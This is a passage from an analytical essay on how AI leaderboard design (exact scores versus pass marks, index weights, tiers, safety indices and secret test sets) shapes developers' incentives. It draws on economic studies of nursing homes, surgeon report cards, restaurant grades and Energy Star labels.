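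The policy led to 1.24 more citations per inspection in for-profit homes, compared with an average of 6.7 across the whole sample. The increase was concentrated in areas far from the published scores:

| Citations per inspection | Average | Estimated effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All aspects | 6.7 | +1.24 |
| Unreported aspects of care | 1.1 | −0.01 |
| Unreported aspects of quality of life and administration | 4.5 | +1.03 |

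Lu's explanation is that the unreported aspects of care differ in how much they have in common with the reported ones. Some have a lot in common with them, so work to raise the scores improved these aspects too, which roughly offset the loss of staff time. Quality of life and administration had less in common with the scores and mainly lost staff time. An AI developer might likewise neglect resistance to misuse while improving honesty, if honesty has more in common with what the leaderboard scores.

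The evidence that the scored aspects really improved is weaker. Only two of the five published measures that Lu examined showed a statistically detectable improvement, and one of those was borderline. Subtracting the last two rows of the table from the first also leaves about 0.2 extra citations for the reported aspects. Lu doesn't give a margin of error for this figure, but it is a reason to suspect that some of the better scores came from better paperwork.

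Nonprofit homes also received more citations after the policy began, although they had started with about one fewer than for-profit homes. Lu concludes that they were just as responsive as for-profit homes. Her estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantially smaller response, but they give little support to the idea that a mission beyond profit, which several AI developers say they have, protects unmeasured work.

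The comparison with AI developers is weakest in how the work is done. Care takes staff time every day, and time spent helping one resident can't be spent on another. A developer needs to find a better training method only once and can then use it for every customer. One piece of work can therefore serve two purposes more easily, so g may be lower than in a nursing home. Lu's companion study also covers only the first few months, when homes had little time to hire people.

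### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The rates took account of how ill patients were, but doctors often know more about a patient than the official data include. A surgeon could therefore improve a published death rate by turning away patients who were sicker than the data indicated.

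*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994, using records of elderly bypass patients and elderly heart attack patients. The heart attack patients were a useful check because hospitals have little choice about admitting emergencies.

After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7–5.3% less ill than before, relative to those elsewhere, as measured by hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such fall in illness, so the population hadn't simply become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6–0.9 percentage points, from 13.1%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients.

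Among the sicker patients, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, but the researchers concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off on balance, at least in the short run. A study of bypass patients alone could have missed this harm, because death rates after surgery can fall when surgeons choose healthier patients.

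Developers have less room to avoid hard cases on AI benchmarks, because every model gets the same questions, but they can choose which test results to publish. On leaderboards based on real working sessions, users may bring their hardest tasks to the models they trust most, much as the hardest surgical cases may go to the most trusted surgeons. A good model could then look worse than it is unless the leaderboard adjusts for difficulty.

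The surgeons also differ from the developer in the two-task example because they could improve their scores by changing whom they treated, without moving effort between tasks. A safety score could have the same weakness if developers could choose which model versions or uses it covered.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

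That last result has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more data and pointed to a large salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in other counties in the region that hadn't changed their grading. The higher inspection scores are therefore poor evidence that the grades made diners healthier.

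Restaurant hygiene grades cover a quality that diners can't easily see. Diners can judge the taste of the food themselves, so a restaurant that neglected its cooking to get a better grade would soon lose customers. AI headline scores, by contrast, mostly measure abilities that customers can partly judge by trying a model, and leave out safety properties that may matter only in rare cases. An equivalent grade for AI would score those safety properties, and developers would still have a commercial reason to make their models useful.

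## Do exact scores or broad grades draw out more effort?

A hygiene grade hides the difference between a restaurant that barely earned its A and one with a spotless kitchen. An exact score would show that difference and give a small reward for each improvement, whereas a grade gives a large reward for reaching one particular level. For some restaurants, and some AI developers, that large reward is the stronger incentive to improve.

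### Two labs and a pass mark

Suppose two labs each choose the quality q of their next model. Quality q costs the stronger lab q²/2 and the weaker lab q². Buyers can't observe quality, so they pay a price equal to the quality they infer from the published rating.

With exact scores, buyers pay each lab q. The stronger lab maximises q − q²/2 and chooses q = 1. The weaker lab maximises q − q² and chooses q = 0.5.

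Now suppose the evaluator publishes only whether a model reaches 0.9. Neither lab has a reason to go beyond 0.9, because buyers wouldn't see the difference. Buyers therefore infer that a passing model has a quality of 0.9 and that a failing model has a quality of 0, since a lab that expects to fail has no reason to spend anything. The weaker lab would earn 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 by passing and nothing by failing, so it passes. The stronger lab also stops at 0.9, so the best model gets worse even though total quality rises.

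With a pass mark of 1.5, the stronger lab passes and earns 1.5 − 1.125 = 0.375. The weaker lab would lose 0.75 by passing, so it gives up.

The evaluator could also fail every model below 0.9 and publish exact scores above it. The stronger lab then goes back to 1, while the weaker lab still makes the effort to reach 0.9.

| What the evaluator publishes | Stronger lab | Weaker lab | Total quality | Total cost |
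|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pass or fail at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.215 |
| Fail below 0.9, exact scores above | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.31 |
| Pass or fail at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

The best pass mark depends on the mix of labs. A weak lab will meet any mark up to 1, and a strong lab will meet any mark up to 2. With two strong labs and one weak one, a mark of 2 gives a total quality of 4, compared with 3 for a mark of 1. With one strong lab and two weak ones, a mark of 2 gives a total of 2, compared with 3 for a mark of 1.

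Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, proves a general version of this for producers who differ in ability and can choose their quality exactly. For many common distributions of ability, the rating that maximizes average quality hides quality below a minimum standard and reveals it exactly above. Zapechelnyuk had already shown this for ratings that involve no chance, provided ability clusters around a single peak. Where high ability is more common than low ability, a pass/fail test works just as well. Where high ability is rarer, the standard should be low enough for the least able producer to meet. AI probably resembles this last case, with a few developers at the frontier and many behind them.

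Xiao also finds cases where the best rating system is partly random. An evaluator could fail models below the standard, give the rest a "pass", and publish detailed assessments of a random selection of those that pass. A weak developer then tries to pass partly because buyers may mistake its model for a better one, and a strong developer tries harder so that a published assessment will set its model apart. Developers in the middle have less reason to try, so this works best when there are few of them.

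### Luck in the score

Pass marks draw out less effort than exact scores when luck plays a large part. Suppose luck adds between 0 and 2 to the quality of the stronger lab's finished model, with every amount equally likely. With exact scores, each extra unit of effort still raises the lab's expected price by 1, so the lab still puts in 1 unit. With a pass mark in the middle of the likely results, models that pass are worth 1 more on average than models that fail, and an extra unit of effort raises the chance of passing by 0.5. That unit therefore raises the expected price by only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the lab puts in 0.5 units.

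The difference comes from how buyers interpret a failure. If luck plays no part, no lab narrowly misses the mark, so buyers take a failure as proof that the lab made no effort. Many failures are near misses when luck is involved, so buyers will still pay something for a model that fails.

Saeedi and Shourideh prove that, with luck and a single kind of effort, exact disclosure draws out the most effort as long as a higher score is always stronger evidence of effort. They also describe two kinds of work for which this condition fails:

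- Risky research makes both breakthroughs and failures more likely. It's then best to group the poor results together, so that a developer isn't punished for a failure that its own effort made more likely.
- Maintenance makes results more consistent, so a very high score is poor evidence of effort. It's then best to group the good results together and publish the bad ones in detail.

AI developers can predict their results in some evaluations better than in others. A developer that knows a benchmark's pass mark can test its model privately and keep training until it passes. A developer entering an arena can't predict the votes as well, and some research projects fail regardless of effort. A pass mark is therefore more likely to increase effort when developers can predict the result.

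### Caring about rank

The discussion so far has assumed that developers care about what buyers pay. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) instead consider students who care mainly about their rank in the class. Suppose a strong student scores 70 without studying and 90 with it, while a weak student scores 40 without studying and 60 with it. With exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to study. If an A starts at 80 and everything below it is a B, the strong student has to study to stay ahead.

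Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that when abilities differ widely, the best absolute grading scheme is always coarse and gives fewer As than there are top students. This argument applies best to a leader that is far ahead, such as Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena's Coding Index, and less well to the main text table, where even the leader could easily lose its place.

They also show that a fixed standard motivates students better than grading on a curve, as long as one student's score doesn't affect another's. Arena's scores are closer to a curve, because every vote for one model counts against another.

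Shared first places may reduce effort, however. *Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) studies contests in which a grade's value comes from what it reveals about ability. The grading scheme that draws out the most effort always singles out the best performer, and whether it should separate the others depends on how ability is distributed. But on Arena, a two-point lead is weak evidence that a model is the best, so a unique first place rewards luck as well as effort.

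### Who agrees to be rated

Coarse grades can also be more informative than exact ones if rating is voluntary. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) assumes that quality is already fixed, firms know their own quality, and applying for a rating has a cost. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4.

With exact grades, only firms above 0.8 apply, because a lower grade wouldn't raise buyers' expectations enough to justify the fee. With a pass mark of 0.5, buyers expect an average quality of 0.75 from firms that pass and 0.25 from the rest. That difference is worth more than the fee, so the whole top half applies, and buyers' average squared error falls from 0.043 to 0.021. A third scheme, which gives a plain "pass" from 0.4 to 0.8 and exact grades above that, reduces the error further, to 0.011.

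Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked this against environmental labels in OECD countries. Only five of the 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. The pattern fits the theory, though certifiers may also choose coarse grades for profit.

Anyone who can buy access to an AI model can test its coding, so coding leaderboards don't need coarse grades to persuade developers to take part. But some safety tests require access to unreleased models or to details of a developer's safeguards. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission may have to offer a simple pass grade, even if exact results would be more useful.

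### Refrigerators that just qualify

If a grade rewards only firms that reach a threshold, they should cluster just above it, which economists call bunching. Energy Star, a US government label for efficient appliances, provides good evidence. A refrigerator qualifies if it uses a set percentage less electricity than the law allows for its type. That percentage rose from 10% to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008.

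*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in these years. Most just met either the legal standard or the label's. Few went further, except when the government had announced a stricter requirement, which it usually did a year ahead. Each time the label's requirement changed, the group of refrigerators that just met it shifted to the new level. Engineering and customers' tastes are unlikely to have changed on the same timetable, so the label is by far the most plausible cause.

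The commercial reward for having the label was fairly small. At one large retailer, 1,193 of 2,752 models lost the label in April 2008, although the refrigerators hadn't changed. Using this and two other natural experiments, Houde estimated that the label added 1–6% to a refrigerator's price.

Bunching alone doesn't show whether the label made refrigerators more efficient overall. *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) simulated the market without Energy Star. More models were at the legal minimum, but a small share went far beyond the label's threshold, and overall efficiency was higher than with the label. This is the same trade-off as in the two-lab example, but here the label's loss at the top outweighed its gain at the bottom. The result depends on the model of demand, in which enough buyers care about energy costs even without a label.

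AI grades could produce the same kind of bunching. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 on EuroSafeAI's scale, and it would still get a B if its score fell by eight points or rose by six.

### Ties and tiers on Arena

Arena used to give each model the best rank consistent with the confidence intervals, so several models could share first place. On 14 November 2025 the platform, then called LMArena, announced that every model would have its own rank, with the uncertainty shown separately as a rank spread. LMArena explained that the old rule favoured models with wide intervals, which were often new models with few votes.

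The new rule still seems to be in force. Hays and colleagues noted in March 2026 that Arena allowed no ties, and Arena still described the same method in August. Its changelog up to 26 October lists no return to shared ranks, although it didn't list the 2025 change either.

Bringing back ties would be harder than it sounds, because a tie rule can group models whose scores clearly differ. Suppose three models score 1507, 1499 and 1491, each with a confidence interval of plus or minus 5. The second model's interval overlaps both of the others, but the first and third don't overlap, so the rank spreads are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Under the definition in LMArena's post, two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, so the first and third would tie even though the first is clearly ahead.

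Tiers based on confidence intervals would also change as votes came in. Quadrupling the number of votes makes an interval about half as wide, so models that share a tier in their first week might be in different tiers a month later, even if the models themselves haven't changed.

Tiers of a fixed width would be more stable, but two models a point apart could end up on opposite sides of a boundary. If the boundaries were 25 points apart, the top twenty models in September could all have been in one tier or split between two, depending on where the boundaries fell.

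It would be very hard to tell from the switch in November 2025 whether unique ranks matter to customers. When LMArena announced it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of Claude were all still contenders for first place, but only Gemini was now ranked first. A researcher could check whether Gemini gained usage from the others, but Gemini 3 Pro joined the table four days later and GPT-5.1 the day after that, and either arrival could also have shifted usage.

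### Would coarser capability ranks help safety?

The two-lab example only partly supports one argument for tiers, which is that developers would stop spending money on tiny leads and might spend some of it on safety. Replacing exact scores with a pass mark of 0.9 reduces the stronger lab's spending from 0.5 to 0.405, but it raises the weaker lab's from 0.25 to 0.81. If safety work competes with capability work for staff and chips, the weaker lab has fewer staff and chips left for safety than it had under exact scores.

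A pass mark of 0.5 would free more resources, because the stronger lab would spend only a quarter as much while the weaker lab carried on as before. However, the best model would be half as good. Coarser ranks therefore free effort mainly by making some capability work unprofitable, and society's loss depends on how valuable that work was.

Some of the effort that exact scores draw out may have little value. In *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026), people make an effort only to earn a better label. Each distinction must take enough effort to earn that people below it don't imitate those above. Removing the lowest distinction therefore reduces the effort required of everyone above it, and buyers lose almost no information because the people it separated were so similar. Whitmeyer proves that some grouping at the bottom is better than exact labels under fairly general conditions, including in winner-take-all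 tournaments. This supports coarser ranks to the extent that developers' spending raises scores without improving models.

With several tiers, the reward for headline work could be small for a developer in the middle of a tier and large for one just below a boundary. If safety and headline work compete, a bigger reward for headline work draws effort away from safety. Tiers would then help safety overall only if most developers were far from a boundary most of the time. They may not stay there, since manufacturers in Energy Star moved their products to the program's threshold.

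Customers would also have to accept the tiers, since a rival leaderboard could provide exact ranks if they preferred them. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) finds that competing schools offer more informative grades than a monopoly does, which leads students to waste more effort on standing out.

### Pass marks for safety

The case for pass/fail is stronger for safety itself. Someone who wants help with a crime can choose whichever model is most willing to give it, so raising the weakest models may matter more than improving the best one. In the two-lab example, a reachable pass mark raises the weaker model. The economist Xiang Hui, quoted by the American Economic Association, similarly argues that ride-hailing passengers don't need a superstar driver, so a platform may do better with a lower bar that removes the worst drivers.

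A ranking is also an odd way to express a minimum, because some model comes first even if all of them are dangerous, and another comes last even if all are safe. With a fixed standard, every developer can pass, and one developer's success doesn't make it harder for another to pass.

The level of the standard matters a great deal, though. If a voluntary standard is too high, weaker developers may give up on it and keep selling their models. A legal requirement would force them to either meet the standard or leave the market.

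A standard also gives developers little reason to exceed it, so someone has to keep raising it as models become more capable. Energy Star's stricter requirements did lead to better refrigerators, but Houde notes that manufacturers may have held back improvements to avoid prompting an even stricter rule. An AI developer could likewise keep a good safety method secret if it expected the method to become compulsory.

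Saeedi and Shourideh's result on maintenance suggests a variation for safety work, much of which aims to make bad behaviour rarer rather than to improve a model's best behaviour. If that description is right, an evaluator should publish exact failure rates for models below the standard and only a pass for those above it. A narrow failure would then look better than a bad one, so a developer would have a reason to keep improving a model even if it couldn't pass this year. Publishing full assessments of some passing models, chosen at random as in Xiao's scheme, might also encourage a few developers to aim higher.

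### The case for exact scores

Exact scores help buyers weigh quality against price. In a tier 100 points wide, the top model would win 64% of votes against the bottom one. A customer who saw only the tier might buy the cheaper model without knowing how much quality they were giving up.

*How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) found that Energy Star, a simple label used on refrigerators, may help some buyers pay attention to energy but may discourage others from working through more accurate information. The 2014 working-paper version, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, estimated that buyers' imperfect information cost $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold.

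Researchers also need exact scores to follow progress. With only ten-point tiers, they would have missed most of the small rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and they couldn't have estimated how much of those rises was luck.

An evaluator can publish both exact scores and broad grades. US refrigerators must carry a label showing their energy use and estimated running cost, but manufacturers' models still clustered at the Energy Star threshold because many buyers relied on the simpler Energy Star label. A leaderboard could show tiers on its front page and exact scores on a linked page. Developers would probably still aim for the tiers if enough of their customers looked only at the front page.

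## How do weights and display steer development?

Most leaderboards combine several results into a published score or tier, and the method they use determines how much a developer gains from improving each result. Even a plain average is a choice of weights, and averaging over tests gives a different score from averaging over questions.

Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight in its Intelligence Index to 40 physics questions and another 10% to accuracy on 3,000 knowledge questions, so one physics question counts as much as 75 knowledge questions. If every question counted equally, physics would hardly affect the ranking.

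### What the Intelligence Index rewards

The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October has nine tests, and six different models led at least one of them.

| Test | What it involves | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
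| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and not guessing (5%) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
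| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus was four points ahead on FrontierCode and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis had dropped FrontierCode and given its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap would have shifted by 1.2 points (15% of 8) in Astra's favor, about enough to reverse their order.

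The new version also made open-weight models look much weaker. The best of them trailed the leader by 3 points under the old version and by 12 under the new one. Harder tests can spread out all the scores, so the wider gap doesn't mean the real shortfall quadrupled, but a buyer who sees only the index may think it did.

Artificial Analysis changed the weights three times in 2026. In January, each of the four categories had 25%. In June, tasks for agents rose to 34% and general knowledge fell to 18%. In September, both had 30%, while coding and science had 20% each, and in October all four returned to 25%. The individual tests changed too. The January revision removed three that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped another because models had nearly mastered it. A developer that spent the summer improving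 at GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that carried 10% in early September, lost that reward in October. Such frequent changes may encourage developers to work on broad abilities that are likely to count in any version.

*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the field knows much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models. If so, developers will probably get better at whatever an evaluator picks, which makes the choice of weights more important.

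Two parts of the current index relate to safety. One is the 5% weight on not guessing. A developer that cut its model's rate of guessing by 30 percentage points would gain 1.5 points on the index, as much as it would from a 10-point improvement on FrontierCode. The other is a rule in AutomationBench-AA that gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition that held at the start and that the model should have left unchanged. None of the nine tests measures resistance to misuse.

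### A small weight may achieve nothing

Raman and colleagues point out that an evaluator can make a capability more valuable to developers by raising its weight. The effect on investment need not be proportional, though. In the earlier example based on their model, two equally able developers each put 1.25 units into coding and 1.25 into writing when the two had equal weights. If we replace writing with safety and give it a weight w, each developer's investment in safety, x, satisfies

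w × ¼ × 1/(1 + x) = 1/18, so x = 4.5w − 1

When the weight on safety drops from 50% to 25%, the amount of safety work developers do (x) falls from 1.25 to 0.125. Below about 22%, they do none, because even a small amount would cost more than it brings in.

The 22% threshold comes from invented costs, and a developer with other reasons to work on safety may already be past it. But an evaluator who gives safety 5% of a composite index shouldn't assume developers will give it 5% of their effort.

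### The best weights in theory

Haupt and colleagues derive the weights a designer should choose, given that a laboratory will respond to them. In their version of the multitask model, the designer publishes a weight for each test item. The laboratory then decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The resulting scores depend partly on luck. The best weights are

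v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where

- v* is the list of best weights, one for each item
- w is the value to society of a better score on each item
- M is improvability, or how much each score rises when the designer puts more weight on an item, including any effect on other items that benefit from the same training
- Σ (sigma) is the noise in the scores
- r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk
- the exponent ⁻¹ is the matrix version of division.

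The derivation first shows that a laboratory facing weights v will produce average scores of Mv. The designer then chooses v to maximise the value of those scores to society, minus the laboratory's costs and the burden of the risk it bears. At the best weights, no small change to any of them would increase this total.

With a single item, improvability x and noise s, the formula becomes

v* = xw / (x + rs)

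If w and r are both 1, the best weight for an item with an improvability of 3 and noise of 1 is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the noise rises to 3, the best weight falls to 0.5, because a risk-averse laboratory is reluctant to spend money on a score that depends heavily on luck. If improvability also falls to 1, the best weight is 0.25.

Without noise, the best leaderboard weights, v*, equal the weights society places on the items, w, no matter how hard each item is to improve. A plain average would then be right only if society valued every item equally.

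Real evaluators have less control than this designer because they set only the relative weights of the tests, not the value of a higher total score.

### An audit of existing test questions

Haupt and colleagues used the three ingredients (value, improvability and noise) to examine OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, common sense, maths and professional knowledge. They estimated each ingredient separately but didn't calculate a full set of best weights.

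The estimate of value came from WORKBank, a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate various tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model, whose judgements people had checked, linked each question to the five work activities that the question drew on most. Weighted by importance, only 6% of the links went to the activities where workers most wanted AI, those where they welcomed it both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% went to activities where they wanted little or no AI.

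Maths did especially badly. For each of the 52 maths questions in a sample of 317, workers preferred at least one general-knowledge question. This is only weak evidence that developers should invest less in maths, because training on maths may also improve a model's reasoning on other tasks. The formula could include that benefit through M, but the audit judged each question separately.

To estimate improvability, the researchers compared 4-billion-parameter EvoLM models that had different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35%, and pretraining on 14%. The median estimated cost of the same improvement was $8,500 for questions where fine-tuning was cheapest, $104,000 where reinforcement learning was, and $250,000 where pretraining was.

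The researchers conclude that equal weights would steer laboratories towards questions where fine-tuning raises scores, and that better weights would reduce this distortion. But their formula also gives more weight to questions where improvement takes fewer resources, other things being equal. Favouring fine-tuning is therefore harmful only if the questions that take more resources are more valuable or less noisy.

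They measured noise with PolyPythias, a set of small models trained several times with different random seeds. The noisiest benchmarks were HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, whose wrong answers are designed to be tempting. Adjusted for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The PolyPythias models had only 410 million parameters. These results, like the cost estimates, may not carry over to the much larger models on public leaderboards.

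### What adding safety would require

Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out safety externalities, which are harms to people other than the model's users. For example, a worker who wants help with chemistry has no particular reason to consider that someone else might use the same model to make a weapon.

To include such harms, a designer would need test items for safety and an estimate of how much society gains from a better score on each. This is very hard to estimate for rare disasters because it depends on how often a model that fails the test would fail in real use, how often those failures would cause harm, and how bad the harm would be.

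The designer would also need to know how training for other abilities affects safety. Researchers could start by running safety tests on the EvoLM models, to see whether those with more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning help with harmful requests more or less often.

Finally, the designer would need to know how noisy the safety score is, because that noise can change the best weights on the other scores too. Suppose that coding and safety are equally valuable, and that a unit of weight on either raises its own score by 1 but lowers the other by 0.5. With r = 1 and no noise, the best weight on each is 1. If the safety score has noise of 1, the best weights fall to 0.43 on safety and 0.71 on coding. Coding's weight falls because a weaker reward for safety does less to offset the harm that coding work does to safety, so the designer should encourage less coding work.

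### Specialists and minorities

A win rate gives a model the same credit for a slightly better answer as for a far better one. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that ordinary win rates can push developers to build similar models, while weighted win rates can reward specialisation by giving more credit for higher-quality answers.

Suppose the only existing model has a quality of 2 in both coding and writing. A developer can build either an all-rounder with a quality of 3 in both, or a specialist with 8 in coding and 1 in writing.

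| | All-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the existing model | 100% | 50% |
| Win rate weighted by the quality of winning answers | 3 | 4 |
| Average quality for users who pick the better model for each task | 3 | 5 |

The ordinary win rate favours essentially a better copy of the existing model, although users who can switch between models would benefit more from the specialist. The weighted version favours the specialist, but it requires information about how good an answer was, and an ordinary vote records only which answer was better.

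Users also differ in what they want. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test, called local stability, for whether a ranking represents them. A ranking passes if, for every number k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the top k to all of the models inside it. In their example with six models, the Bradley-Terry ranking fails at k = 3 because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer model f to all of the top three. Moving f to second place would solve the problem.

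A developer could then reach the top of the table by building an excellent model for a large minority. But the leaderboard would need more comparisons from each user, since one vote per user can't show whether the same people consistently prefer the same models. The number needed grows roughly in line with k.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak. When the researchers' method chooses a top group of k models, it keeps the share of dissatisfied users below about 16/k. This allows up to 80% for a top twenty and sets no limit for a top ten, since 16/10 is more than 100%. The method did much better in experiments based on LMArena data, where the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes failed the test. These experiments measured how well rankings represented users, but did not test whether developers would build different models in response.

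### Average performance and reliability

Averages can also hide unreliable behaviour. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that are easy for people. The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

A consistency score changes which improvements are worth making. If a model is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it will get the same question right five times in a row 86% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 98% adds one point to an ordinary average but 4.5 points to the five-in-a-row score. For a model that is right half the time, one more point of accuracy adds 0.3 points to that score. Consistency scores therefore encourage developers to remove rare failures from tasks that a model has nearly mastered, which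 is also the aim of much safety work. They give developers less reason to work on tasks that are still very hard.

Artificial Analysis uses a five-in-a-row rule for a data analysis test outside the Intelligence Index. Its separate Decision Index instead averages consistency with other components, so a developer can make up for a poor consistency result with better results on the others. According to Artificial Analysis, the consistency component checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options move or the wording changes.

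How an index scores partly finished work also matters. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, which gives partial credit if the model breaks no guardrail. But Astra finished every part of the task without a violation in only 41.6% of cases. The index uses the higher figure. If it used the lower one, a developer would gain nothing when its model got further through a task without finishing it.

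An even stricter approach would rate a model by its lowest score across several dimensions. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score from EuroSafeAI would fall from 73 to 51. Its developer could then raise the overall score only by improving on that weakest dimension, whereas under the average, improving a strong dimension helps just as much. However, if the scores are noisy, the lowest one is often partly bad luck, so a developer might spend money fixing a weakness that doesn't exist.

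### What readers see first

An evaluator can avoid weighing safety against capability by publishing a separate score for each. Artificial Analysis did this on 1 December 2026, when it launched a Safety Index beside its Intelligence Index. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the new index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. A model can't make up for a poor safety score by being good at coding, but buyers can easily ignore the whole index.

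Separate scores also give developers more first places to compete for. Hays and colleagues assume that developers value being best in a class of models, because developers often submit models that rank below their own earlier ones, which a desire to be first overall can't explain. "Safest model" could be such a class, if customers care about it.

The launch article for the Safety Index includes a chart of safety against intelligence. A developer could use such a chart to advertise the safest model at a given level of intelligence. But the most intelligent model also looks good on the chart, however unsafe it is, because no other model beats it on both measures.

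Readers may never look beyond the default view. In September, the charts on the front page of Artificial Analysis showed 24 of the 644 models unless a visitor added more. The site also offered to recommend models based on a buyer's priorities, but the priorities it listed didn't include safety.

College rankings provide causal evidence that presentation matters. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied how students responded to U.S. News magazine's rankings. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, moving up one place raised a college's applications by about 1%. When it listed colleges alphabetically, their implied ranks had no effect, even though readers had the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks. If AI buyers behave similarly, an unsorted safety column will have much less influence than a safety ranking. Artificial Analysis or Arena could test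 this by showing some visitors a table sorted by capability and others the same table sorted by safety, then comparing which models each group later uses.

A leaderboard can also draw attention to the worst models by listing them first. The research organisation FAR.AI sorts its leaderboard from least to most secure, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This order gives developers with weak safeguards a reason to improve them so that they move down the table, but it gives developers with strong safeguards less publicity.

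A leaderboard could go further and require a minimum safety result before it lists a model. No amount of coding ability could then make up for failing, and a developer would risk losing all the publicity that comes with its rank. But leaving a model out hides the failure from buyers, who may assume that nobody has tested it yet. Listing the model without a rank and explaining why would be more informative.

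Such a rule would be hard to introduce quickly. The Safety Index covered 56 models at launch, so applying the rule to the hundreds of models on the main site would remove most of them only because they had no safety score. The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, so a model could meet the minimum and still be unsafe in those ways.

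## Does keeping the test secret broaden what developers work on?

Artificial Analysis publishes what its Safety Index measures, so developers know that manipulation and data privacy don't count towards it. If they had to guess what it measured, some might work on those properties in case they counted.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, turns this idea into a mathematical model. The problem it studies can arise even if the questions never leak, because a developer that knows a benchmark covers only coding and maths has a reason to neglect everything else.

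### What each side knows

The model starts with a list of every task that matters to society, each with a weight for how much it matters, which the researchers call its social relevance. The evaluator knows of only some of these tasks and can run tests for even fewer. The developer also knows of only some, but these may include tasks the evaluator doesn't know of, because large developers run private tests. Some tasks may be unknown to both.

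The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing the test tasks, which may involve chance.
2. The developer sees both and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants the best average performance across all tasks, including those it can't test, with each task weighted by its social relevance.

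Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee that the developer builds the best model for society. Any model that doesn't get the top score could be so much better than the others at some task outside the test that it is the best model overall, but the developer will still build the top-scoring one.

This proves that bad cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much society loses in a typical one. If the untested qualities improve along with the tested ones, a published test may do little harm.

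### A test drawn at random

Suppose the evaluator instead draws one task at random from its own set, after the developer has chosen its model, and the score is the model's performance on that task. The developer doesn't know what is in the set, so it has to guess how likely each task is to come up. Its best plan is to maximise its average performance weighted by those probabilities. Compared with the best possible model, society then loses at most

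4B × TV

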